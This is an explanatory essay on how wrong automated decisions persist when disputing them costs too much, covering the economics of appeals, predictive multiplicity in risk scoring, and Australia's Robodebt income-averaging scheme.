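# Wrong automated decisions that stand because disputing them costs too much

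## When people dispute a decision, and when they do not

Government agencies, lenders, insurers and online platforms use automated systems to calculate debts, cancel permits, score applicants and take down videos, and some of these decisions are wrong. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to have a decision re-examined and, if it is wrong, reversed. Where contestability is weak, a wrong decision can stand for years, often because objecting would burden the affected person more than the error does.

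*What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the case of Mr D, a foreign citizen living in Australia with his wife and two children. In October 2023 an automated process at the Department of Home Affairs cancelled his bridging visa, which let him stay lawfully while his case was pending. He had applied for a protection visa, the kind that Australia grants to refugees. The department refused, and he appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which split the family's case between two divisions and turned down his request for a joint hearing. One division set the refusal aside and sent his application back to the department. Three months later the other division dealt with his wife's application and added that it had no jurisdiction over his, because the tribunal had already decided it. The department recorded the finding of no jurisdiction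 but left out the reason. That entry triggered the automatic cancellation under a regulation meant for people who have not made a proper application for review, even though Mr D had made one and won.

His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. Officials told Mr D to apply for one. They refused his first application on the ground that he had no live application for a protection visa, which was false. They refused his second because nobody had revoked the cancellation. That was true, but the department had all the information it needed to see that the cancellation was unlawful, and did not check. Meanwhile, Mr D's employer had suspended him and the family had no income. When he complained, the department replied that it could not reconsider an application it had already decided, and told him to stop sending new complaints. His third application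 succeeded. The correction had taken over two months and came without an explanation or an apology. Nobody told Mr D about the government's compensation scheme for defective administration; the department later pointed out to the Ombudsman that its website had information about the scheme. The department accepted all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, which included apologies and a review of how it records tribunal decisions.

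### Standing, evidence and willingness

Mr D was still better placed to dispute the decision than most people in his position. A person who disputes a decision needs standing, which means that the agency or court recognises them as entitled to challenge it. They also need evidence, and how much depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if neither proves anything. Finally, they must be willing to go through with the dispute. Mr D had standing as the visa holder, his lawyer had the tribunal's decision as evidence, and he had a strong reason to persist because his family's only income was at stake. Even so, he needed three applications.

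The reasons people don't dispute a decision are often mundane. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) recounts findings by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that some American state governments using algorithms gave people no notice of a decision, while others explained it badly or did not say how to appeal. These people can in principle go to court, but cost, time and ignorance of their rights may stop them. The paper also analyses 65 submissions on Australia's proposed ethics framework for AI. The submitters agreed that contestability exists to protect individuals, but they agreed on little else about its nature.

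Contesting a decision means showing that it was wrong on the facts as they already stood. It is sometimes confused with recourse, which in computer science means the ability to change a model's output by changing the inputs one can act on. A refused borrower might receive a list of changes that would get the loan approved, such as raising their income by a given amount. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) points out that this assumes the decision was correct and leaves the applicant to come back with better inputs. If the lender has recorded the applicant's income wrongly, following the advice would mean earning enough extra money to offset the lender's mistake.

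Mr D's lawyer presented proof of an error and asked the department to correct it, but the department invited Mr D to apply again. The old decision then obstructed the new application, because officials treated the cancellation as valid until someone set it aside. Recourse of this kind can help someone a system has judged correctly, but it does not correct an error.

### When a dispute is worth bringing

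Willingness is the condition that a little arithmetic can make precise. Let p be the chance of winning, S the sum at stake, C the cost of the dispute in time and money, and K the risk of retaliation or further loss, expressed as a sum of money. A person disputes a decision when

p × S > C + K.

Suppose an agency sends someone a demand for 2,000 that they do not owe. They have no payslips from the period and put their chance of winning, p, at 0.4, so a dispute is worth 800 to them. It would take 30 hours of telephone calls, forms and waiting, which costs them 900 at 30 an hour, so they pay the demand even if K is zero. Now suppose the agency hands over the records behind its calculation, which make the mistake plain and raise p to 0.9. The debt is no more false than it was before, but the dispute is now worth 1,800 against the same cost of 900, so it makes sense to bring it.

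If the agency sends out ten thousand such demands and does not share its records, it collects 20 million that nobody owes, and none of the debts is worth disputing alone. A joint case with legal costs of a million would cost each of the ten thousand people 100. But someone has to discover that they all have the same problem, and a court has to let them bring the case together.

K was zero in the example, but it seldom is in practice. The department that Mr D was complaining about, for instance, still had to decide on his protection visa. The rule also leaves out differences between people. Some will spend more than 2,000 to clear their name, while others dread a hearing so much that they drop a dispute they would probably win. An hour off work also costs a shift worker more than it does a salaried worker.

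The rule is a version of a standard result in the economics of litigation. In *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell 2003), a plaintiff sues when suing costs less than the expected benefit. Shavell notes that at American lawyers' rates, even people certain to win will not sue over smaller losses. In one of his examples, accidents cause losses of 1,000 dollars each and happen with a probability of 10 per cent, and a precaution costing 10 dollars would cut that probability to 1 per cent. Suing costs the victim 3,000 dollars, so no victim sues and nobody takes the precaution. Society bears an expected loss of 100 dollars. If victims were willing to sue, the total would be 70 dollars, including both sides' legal costs. An agency that never hears from the people it wrongly charges likewise has no financial reason to prevent those errors.

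### Naming, blaming and claiming

All this applies to people who already suspect a mistake, and many never do. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes the stages that lead to a dispute. In naming, a person recognises that an experience has injured them. In blaming, they attribute the injury to someone else's fault and believe that something might be done, which makes it a grievance. In claiming, they take the grievance to whoever seems responsible and ask for a remedy. A dispute begins when the other side rejects the claim in whole or in part, and a delay that the claimant reads as resistance counts as a rejection. The paper's running example is the shipyard worker with asbestosis. Workers who took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath did not see themselves as injured, so they made no claim.

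Someone who receives a false debt notice can drop out anywhere along this path. They may assume the figure is right, or find it odd but conclude that they filled in a form badly. Felstiner and colleagues observe that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an injury or to complain of one. Others may grumble to a friend and pay. Those who consult a lawyer may be persuaded to drop the matter. Felstiner and colleagues cite a study of consumer complaints in which lawyers typically talked their clients out of small grievances.

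In their account, most of the loss happens early, before any institution has heard of the problem. If that is right, waiving fees and opening small claims courts will mainly help people who have already named and blamed, and may widen the gap between them and everyone else. In terms of the rule, such reforms lower C for people who are already weighing whether to dispute. The article offers a framework but few measurements, and Felstiner and colleagues concede that it is hard to count injuries that the injured have not noticed. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a later review of 572 articles that use or cite it, describes a process that can return to earlier stages, whereas the original presented a linear sequence, though Felstiner and colleagues had themselves called the stages unstable.

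Other people can help a person come to dispute a decision. After a woman described on a Chicago television programme how she had won damages from the police for a strip search during a traffic stop, hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* draws on interviews with people seeking land deeds near Chennai and affordable housing around Boston, and with the charity workers, lawyers and officials who dealt with them. People needed clear information about a decision to challenge it, but that was far from enough, and the patient work of intermediaries did most to make a challenge possible. Neither case involved an algorithm, so the finding applies to automated decisions only by analogy, but a computer-generated letter is no easier to answer alone. The finding is also a reason not to generalise too far from the example of the 2,000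 debt, in which the agency's records alone were enough to bring the person forward.

### Appeals as a way of finding errors

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gave the classic argument for relying on the injured party to dispute a wrong decision. Losing parties know things about the decision that the authorities do not. If those harmed by a mistake appeal and those who lost fairly do not, the appeal body needs to review only a small set of cases in which errors are likely. That is cheaper than taking more care over every case at the start.

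Whether only wronged parties appeal depends on the cost of an appeal. Shavell's later restatement gives an example in which an appeal court reverses 80 per cent of mistaken decisions and 30 per cent of correct ones, and a reversal is worth 100,000 dollars to the appellant. An appeal is then worth 80,000 dollars to a wronged party and 30,000 dollars to a party who lost correctly. If an appeal costs 50,000 dollars, only wronged parties appeal. In his *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996), Shavell writes the condition as Rc > c > Rn, where Rc is the expected return from an appeal after an error, Rn is the expected return after a correct decision and c is the cost. The state can charge a fee if c is too low or pay a subsidy if it is too high.

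The debt of 2,000 fits this scheme, but an example with invented figures shows where the scheme fails. In this example, one debt in five is false. A reviewer who has the agency's records cancels 90 per cent of false debts and 10 per cent of real ones, while a reviewer without the records cancels 40 per cent of each.

| Situation | Value of appeal if the debt is false | Value of appeal if the debt is real | Cost | Who appeals |
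|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debtor and reviewer both have the records | 1,800 | 200 | 900 | Only the wronged |
| The same, with a costlier procedure | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 | Nobody |
| Reviewer lacks the records | 800 | 800 | 900 | Nobody |
| Debtor lacks the records and cannot tell whether the debt is false | 520 | 520 | 900 | Nobody |

When an appeal costs too much, c is no longer below Rc, but a subsidy of 1,000 would make the costlier procedure worth using for people who were wronged, and for nobody else. Missing evidence is a harder problem. Shavell assumes that litigants can recognise an error and that the appeal body is more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one. If debtors lack the records, they cannot tell whether the decision was wrong, so any subsidy large enough to make them appeal would also attract everyone whose debt is correct. The reviewer could still identify the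 false debts, but only by examining every case, which is the expense that appeals were supposed to avoid. If the reviewer lacks the records, the reviewer is no more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one, and more appeals only produce more guesses. Shavell lists imperfect sorting and litigants who cannot recognise errors as the main limits on the theory.

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, raised another objection. If only wronged parties appeal, a rational judge will infer from the appeal itself that the decision was wrong and reverse it. Everyone who lost will then appeal, so appeals will no longer separate wrong decisions from right ones. Shavell replied that procedure limits judges to considering what happened at trial. That seems a fair answer for courts, and the danger with small automated decisions is that too few people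 appeal. Even so, actual appeals separate wrong decisions from right ones only loosely. According to Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, whereas a fifth would fail in his example, where only wronged parties appeal. Such figures reveal little about the decisions that nobody appealed, as Michigan's unemployment fraud findings will show.

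The threat of appeal is also supposed to discourage wrong decisions. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models a decision-maker who wants to avoid reversal and so keeps each error just small enough that appealing is not worth the cost. With several levels of appeal, the error can be as large as the combined cost of appealing at every level. Where only one side can appeal, as with claimants of social security benefits, the threat restrains only decisions that go against that side. Software has no reputation or salary to protect, so the threat can restrain only the people who run it, and only if those affected would actually appeal. Shavell finds that appeals cost less than random checks of decisions because they use what litigants know, an advantage that shrinks as litigants know less.

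Shavell shows that a state with a working appeal system should spend less on the accuracy of first decisions than it otherwise would, because appeals will correct some of the mistakes. An agency that automates its first decisions and relies on complaints to find the mistakes is making the same saving, which is sound only if people do complain.

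## How an automated output can be arbitrary and still look certain

If an agency relies on complaints to find its mistakes, the people who receive its decisions need to be able to tell a doubtful one from a solid one. Automated decisions usually don't show which they are. For example, fraud-detection software may estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that each claim is fraudulent. The agency picks a threshold, say 0.5, and sends the same letter to every claimant above it, whether the estimate was 0.51 or 0.99.

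If the scores are accurate probabilities, 49 of every 100 people who score 0.51 are innocent, compared with one of every 100 who score 0.99. An innocent person who knew their score was 0.51 would have reason to expect a sympathetic reviewer, and might then decide that the decision was worth disputing, but the letter doesn't give the score.

The choice of threshold trades false accusations against missed frauds. Let q be the probability of fraud, F the harm done by a false accusation and M the harm done by missing a fraud. Accusing someone does less expected harm than leaving them alone when (1 − q) × F < q × M, or equivalently when q > F / (F + M). A threshold of 0.5 therefore treats the two harms as equal. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold should be 0.9, and someone who scores 0.51 should not be accused.

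### Wrong, arbitrary and confident

An output is wrong if it does not match the facts. It is arbitrary if an equally defensible model, setting or run would have produced a different output, even though nothing about the person changed. Confidence depends on how far the score is from the threshold. In the invented cases below, the agency uses one model but could have used another that is just as accurate, and all four claimants get the letter.

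| Claimant | Truth | Score from the model in use | Score from the alternative | The accusation is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Innocent | 0.51 | 0.48 | Wrong and arbitrary |
| Ben | Innocent | 0.99 | 0.98 | Wrong but not arbitrary |
| Carla | Guilty | 0.95 | 0.20 | Correct but arbitrary |
| Dev | Guilty | 0.97 | 0.99 | Correct and not arbitrary |

Ben's file might contain another person's earnings, in which case any reasonable model would flag him. Mr D lost his visa in a similar way, since any program that applied the regulation to the department's incomplete record would have cancelled it. Comparing models would not help Ben, who needs someone to correct the file. Carla's score looks as certain as Dev's, but hers depends on which model the agency happened to choose.

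Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, also distinguish a decision that gets the facts wrong from one that the evidence did not justify. If 0.51 is the right estimate for someone with Ana's records, the agency followed its own policy correctly and still accused an innocent person. They add that equally good models can conflict either when all their scores are close to the threshold, as Ana's are, or when the scores are spread widely on both sides of it, as Carla's are. Publishing the score would alert Ana to the possible conflict, but not Carla.

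### Predictive multiplicity

Cases like Ana's and Carla's arise because there is rarely a single best model. Developers train a model on past cases, and many different models may fit those cases about equally well. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of such models with conflicting predictions, and shows how to measure it.

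The developer starts with the model they would normally use, the baseline, and notes its error rate. They then choose a tolerance, such as one percentage point, and consider every model of the same type whose error rate exceeds the baseline's by no more than that. The tolerance is usually above zero because a model that does slightly worse on past cases may do better on new ones. Researchers call the resulting collection the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. The last step is to compare predictions person by person, for which Marx and colleagues offer two measures:

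- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model from the set.

Two models that each classify 80 out of 100 people correctly can still disagree about many of them. When there are only two possible answers, exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree. Each model makes 20 mistakes, so they disagree about 20 + 20 − 2s people, where s is the number of people both get wrong. If they make the same 20 mistakes, they never disagree. If they share 12, they disagree about 16 people. If they share none, they disagree about 40, and the developer cannot use accuracy to choose between the two sets of 40 answers.

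Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. This limit is lower for more accurate models. For example, two models that are each 99 per cent accurate can disagree about at most two people in 100.

Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy, because each additional model may conflict with the baseline on different people. In an example from the same paper, 100 people fall into four groups of 25, and each of four models gets a different group wrong. Each model is 75 per cent accurate, and any two disagree on 50 people. Whichever model is used, all 100 people could have received a different decision from another, equally accurate model.

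Marx and colleagues also trained their own simple models on real records, including data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. On the ProPublica data, a model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave over 17 per cent of people a different prediction from the best one, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44 per cent.

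When the output is a score, counting changed predictions treats a shift from 0.48 to 0.51 as a conflict but ignores a larger shift from 0.55 to 0.95, which doesn't cross the decision threshold. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) instead counts the people whose estimated risk moves by at least a chosen amount. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that the estimates vary most near the threshold and that this variation disproportionately affects minority groups.

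### Reoffending scores in Catalonia

These measures show how bad the problem could be, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines how bad it is for a tool in daily use. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. It turns 43 facts, such as the prisoner's age at first offence and level of education, into a rating of low, medium or high risk. Prison staff use the rating in evaluations that judges consider when deciding on parole.

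Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 prison releases between 2010 and 2019. They built simple scoring systems from the earlier records and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, whose conduct over the next five years was known. They found 78 systems with similar accuracy and similarly small gaps in error rates between groups. Two systems picked at random gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91 per cent of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of people. For the other 30 per cent or so, the prediction depended on which system was used.

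That is far more agreement than accuracy alone would guarantee. Singh and Castillo derive a formula for the lowest possible agreement. It gives roughly 54 per cent for 78 systems that are each right 65 per cent of the time, which is about the accuracy of the models their search started from. The systems gave quite different weights to the same facts but mostly made mistakes about the same people, and their disagreements clustered near the threshold. Catalonia therefore has many cases like Ana's in the table and few like Carla's.

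This result is hard to compare with the 44 per cent for the COMPAS data, though it looks milder. Marx and colleagues searched all the simple models within their tolerance, whereas Singh and Castillo counted conflicts only among the 78 they found, so a fuller search could raise their figure. Singh and Castillo also required that signs of rehabilitation never raise a person's score, and they suggest that such restrictions may have excluded some models that would have disagreed.

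Singh and Castillo's remedy is to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems produces. This cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as risks to 28 per cent, from 43 per cent under the models that the search started from, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. RisCanvi itself missed 84 per cent of reoffenders. Singh and Castillo describe the policy as a built-in appeal, because prisoners get the result of a successful objection without having to know that other models exist. The additional missed reoffenders put the public at risk. The argument for this policy is strongest for punitive decisions, where resolving doubt in favour of the accused is already a legal principle.

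The study covers predictions, not how staff and judges use them. A score can still be used against a prisoner after human reviewers lower it. Singh and Castillo cite press reports of cases in which evaluation teams lowered a high RisCanvi rating and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still used the original score to oppose parole.

### Which score the admissions officers saw

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether arbitrary differences between models affect the final decision. They worked with a highly selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict admission, using the same method and kinds of information, but trained one on one year of past applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate. Beside each application, admissions officers saw a score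 from 1 to 10 produced by one of the two models, chosen at random.

In the experiment, the two models gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. These 14,305 people were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when the higher score was shown instead of the lower one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce consistently larger effects.

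The data do not rule out an effect of up to about one percentage point. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so one point would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

The setting also favoured independent judgement. The officers were experienced and had essays and recommendation letters to consider, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers largely ignored the scores or used them while discounting small differences. They also cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences, although judges departed from the scores for young defendants. When software sends the letter itself, as it did when it cancelled Mr D's visa, no person has the chance to discount its output first.

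### Verdicts from language models

A scoring formula gives the same answer each time it receives the same inputs, but a language model may not. It writes its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece at random from the likely continuations, so two runs on the same file can produce different verdicts. Operators can turn off the random selection, but tiny differences in how the servers do the arithmetic can still change a close choice. Rewording the instructions or updating the model can also change the verdict.

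The agreement rate that Singh and Castillo calculated across models can also be calculated across runs. If a language model returns a verdict of fraud on a file in 70 per cent of runs, the chance that two runs agree is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent. If the agency takes the majority verdict from 11 runs, the result will be fraud about 92 per cent of the time. Repetition makes the output more stable, but if the file contains someone else's earnings, it will mostly make the error more consistent. The claimant normally sees only one verdict. To show that it was arbitrary, they would need the same model version, instructions and settings, all of which the agency controls.

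When a model is asked how sure it is, it generates the figure in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the figure may not match how often the model is right. To check, someone has to collect cases with known outcomes in which the model stated, say, 90 per cent confidence, and count how many it got right. If it was right in 70 out of 100, a reviewer who trusts the stated figure will let through 30 mistakes while expecting 10.

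### One arbitrary decision and many

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary decision usually does not wrong the person it affects. They use "arbitrary" in a slightly different sense, to describe a decision made by a method that serves the decision-maker's own goals less well than another available method would. For example, an employer who interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces will miss good workers. But a rejected applicant who objects to the arbitrariness is in effect claiming that the employer owed them a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think such a duty exists.

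They give the same reply to the complaint that the employer failed to treat like cases alike. Applicants are alike only in relation to some purpose, such as finding people who are good at the job, so this complaint also amounts to saying that the employer served its purpose badly. They do make exceptions, accepting that an employer who announces criteria and then ignores them may wrong people who relied on the announcement. They also accept that racial discrimination is wrong whether or not it is arbitrary, and that the stakes in criminal justice are high enough to create a duty of accuracy.

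Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many decision-makers use the same system. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses one sound applicant in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse about 3 sound applicants in every 10,000, but if they share one model, they will all refuse the same 2,000. Creel and Hellman hold that exclusion from work or credit on this scale needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule has none. Using separate suppliers may not help if the suppliers train their models on the same data. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes shared systems as bottlenecks and attributes them partly to how few organisations can afford to build their own.

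Creel and Hellman propose that each decision-maker pick a model at random, for each decision, from a set of equally good ones. An applicant whom one model misjudges would then have a chance elsewhere, and the decisions would lose little or no accuracy. But people often dislike randomness in such decisions, as Singh and Castillo mention.

The main reply, from Hedden and Raghavan (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, is that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves the same number of people without work as a variety of algorithms would. The first firm hires its favourite, the next firm hires the best of those remaining, and so on. With three candidates, two firms and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of not getting a job under either arrangement. They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because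 outcomes can be traced to a single ranking.

This is a good answer for hiring, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, a variety of algorithms would give a person a better chance of being hired, though this assumes more jobs. Fraud systems commonly do use a fixed threshold. Clearing one person doesn't require accusing another, so a shared model can lead to accusations against people whom a second model would have cleared. Their point about detection applies better to fraud, since one mistake repeated in ten thousand letters is easier to prove and correct than ten thousand unrelated mistakes.

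Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can also fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any one of them alone. Hedden and Raghavan agree that a variety of algorithms brings in more information, but argue that a single system combining them all could do at least as well, if such a system can be built.

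*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness and machine learning, disputes the claim about single decisions. It argues that when the stakes are high, even private decision-makers owe people good reasons out of respect for their interests, and that being able to try another employer or lender does little to weaken that obligation. Governments often have a legal duty to give their rules a rational basis, because they hold a monopoly over many important decisions. If a welfare agency wrongly accuses someone of fraud, they cannot take their claim to a competing agency, so a single arbitrary model is enough to shut them out.

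## Robodebt: welfare debts calculated from averaged income

Robodebt, as it was popularly called, was a scheme under which the Australian government demanded money back from welfare recipients on the basis of a flawed calculation. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare office Centrelink, started it in 2015, moved it online in July 2016 and stopped relying on the calculation alone in November 2019. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Terry Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Carney is a law professor who ruled against the scheme as a tribunal member, so he is not neutral, but the public inquiry was just as critical. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led that inquiry and published its findings in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

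The scheme's software used division, not a predictive model, and always gave the same answer for the same figures. The false debts, like the false accusation against Ben in the previous section, were therefore not arbitrary.

### From annual income to a fortnightly debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings as they go. Employers told the tax office only what they had paid each worker over a financial year, which runs from July to June. According to the Royal Commission's report, the department turned that annual figure into a debt in five steps:

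1. It obtained the employer's figure from the tax office.
2. Its software compared the figure with what the person had told Centrelink and flagged any discrepancy.
3. It asked the person to go online and explain the difference.
4. If the person did not reply, accepted the figure or could not explain the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
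5. Wherever this average was high enough to have reduced the person's benefit, the software recorded an overpayment, and the total became a debt.

Suppose someone earns 1,200 dollars a fortnight from July to December, then loses the job and lives on benefit until June. While on benefit, they truthfully report that they are earning nothing. The employer reports 15,600 dollars for the year, which averages 600 dollars a fortnight over 26 fortnights. Under a simplified income test, the first 150 dollars of fortnightly income don't affect the benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents.

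| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 1,200 | 0 |
| Averaged earnings | 600 | 600 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | Not on benefit | 0 |
| Reduction based on the average | Not on benefit | 225 |

Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, the false debt comes to 2,925 dollars. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the total to 3,217.50 dollars.

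The software often used the employment dates the employer had supplied. If these were right, it would spread the 15,600 dollars over 13 fortnights, arrive at the true wage and find no debt. But Deanna Amato, who later took the department to court, had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then studied on a student benefit, and the department averaged her wages over all twelve months.

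Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. Few recipients with earnings had such steady pay, according to the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, writing on the blog Austaxpolicy. Income was stable over the year for fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments, around 5 per cent of those on unemployment or student benefits, and between 5 and 10 per cent of parents. More than 80 per cent of those with variable incomes had periods when they earned at least 200 dollars a fortnight more or less than their average.

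The department had evidence before Robodebt began that averaging was a poor way to work out what people owed. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff worked out by hand. That figure includes debts that were too small as well as too large, so it does not mean that 95 per cent of the people owed nothing.

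Officials had used averaging before, but seldom, and usually when the recipient agreed it matched their real income. They had also reviewed far fewer people. The new scheme began with about 867,000 discrepancies from the three financial years to June 2013. Officers had already examined about 20,000 files for each of those years, and the Royal Commission thought they had probably found most of the real overpayments. The department was therefore applying a less reliable method to people who were less likely to owe anything.

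A lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised in 2014 that debts calculated from averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal ministers considered in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that how officials assessed income would not change.

### Proving that a debt was false

Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file, spoke to the recipient and used their legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the employer's figure or accept the debt. They might need payslips from up to five years earlier, which nobody had told them to keep. A Centrelink whistleblower reported in 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the automated result against evidence the recipient or employer had already supplied.

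The person in the example would need all 13 payslips from July to December to show that none of the 15,600 dollars was earned while on benefit. If three are missing, 3,600 dollars remain unexplained. The department could have settled the matter by asking the employer for the fortnightly figures.

In a 2015 pilot, the department tried to contact 2,600 recipients, and about 60 per cent did not respond. The Royal Commission concluded that at full scale, 60 per cent of reviews could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate, because the department would use averaged income when people did not respond. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from reaching her.

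Failing to reply was weak evidence that a person owed a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that disadvantage, disability or distress prevented some people from replying. The department used file markers to identify vulnerable people, but staff applied them inconsistently and they often lapsed. Felstiner and colleagues described people who never turn an injury into a claim, and under Robodebt such people were the most likely to have a debt calculated from averaged income.

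The public argument about accuracy focused on people who had replied. The department announced that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate, which the department denied. Those 20 per cent were cases in which the review found no debt. The false debts were among the 80 per cent, so neither figure measures how many there were. In the three financial years from July 2017, the department used averaging to calculate between 52 and 66 per cent of debts.

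### What it cost to object

The Royal Commission called the online system an abject failure. The department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, and some staff felt they had too little training to help people in distress. In February 2017 the department added a manual step before the software could average anyone's income. It kept the averaging method, so an employee who followed the procedure would still produce a false debt.

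The department could take money from people who ignored the demand. Recipients had 28 days from a debt notice to arrange repayment, after which the department automatically withheld part of their benefit. It could also order banks and the tax office to hand over former recipients' savings or tax refunds, and software generated most of those orders. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Centrelink took 11,500 dollars from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017. The rule in the first section compares the value of a dispute with its cost, but a person who has already lost the money must also manage without it during the dispute.

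The department paid private debt collectors on commission and required them to warn people about the severe measures it could take. The department could stop people with unpaid debts from leaving the country. Parliament had also removed the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, so people could not wait for a debt to expire.

Some people who complained publicly also faced retaliation, which is K in the rule. When newspapers criticised the scheme in early 2017, the government used the media to counter individual recipients who had complained. The Royal Commission judged that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about recipients to discourage criticism.

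Recipients also described feeling vilified and worn down by the accusation that they owed money. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after becoming caught up in the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

### Tribunal rulings that settled one case at a time

People who did object could apply to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. A first review of a welfare decision was free, and applicants did not need a lawyer. Tribunal members could examine the evidence afresh and replace the department's decision, a power that reviewers of Australia's later aged care assessments do not have.

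On 8 March 2017, Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, using its own powers to obtain them. He ruled the same way four more times that year.

The Canberra Times reports that in 431 cases going back to 2016, the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the Royal Commission, put the number at 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. In another 114 cases, tribunal members accepted averaging.

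On the higher count, there were 545 rulings on averaging, and 79 per cent went against it. That is about one ruling for every 1,450 of the 794,000 debts. Other disputes may have ended before a ruling or concerned different questions, so this is not the appeal rate, but it suggests that independent reviewers examined the method behind few of the debts.

The department did not appeal against Carney's rulings, but it kept averaging income. One of its lawyers had concluded that the March ruling contained no legal error and that there were no grounds for appeal. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the head of the appeals branch did not read the March ruling. She told the Royal Commission that even a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. But her branch had included the ruling in a summary of cases about the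 scheme.

A tribunal ruling decides only the case before it. The tribunal held first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, so recipients could not learn from each other's successes. An appeal to the tribunal's second level would have made the issue public, and a further appeal to a court could have produced a binding precedent. Recipients who won had no reason to appeal, and the department chose not to, which kept the legal question away from any court that could have stopped the scheme.

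The department defended itself by saying that tribunal members disagreed. The 114 favourable decisions show that they did, but according to the Royal Commission, the members who made them did not consider the legal provisions relevant to whether averaging was lawful. The disagreement was also a good reason to ask a court to settle the question. Officials also claimed they had wanted to spare recipients the strain of an appeal. The Royal Commission was sceptical, and noted that in 2018 the Department of Social Services had dropped an appeal that would have made the question of legality public.

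Shavell's theory treats appeals as a way to find errors cheaply, and Robodebt appeals did this in part, since wronged people came forward and most rulings favoured them. But the theory works only if the agency that made the mistake corrects similar cases or loses enough from reversals to change its behaviour. If a thousand people each receive a false debt of 2,925 dollars and only one wins the money back, the agency can still collect about 2.9 million dollars from the other 999.

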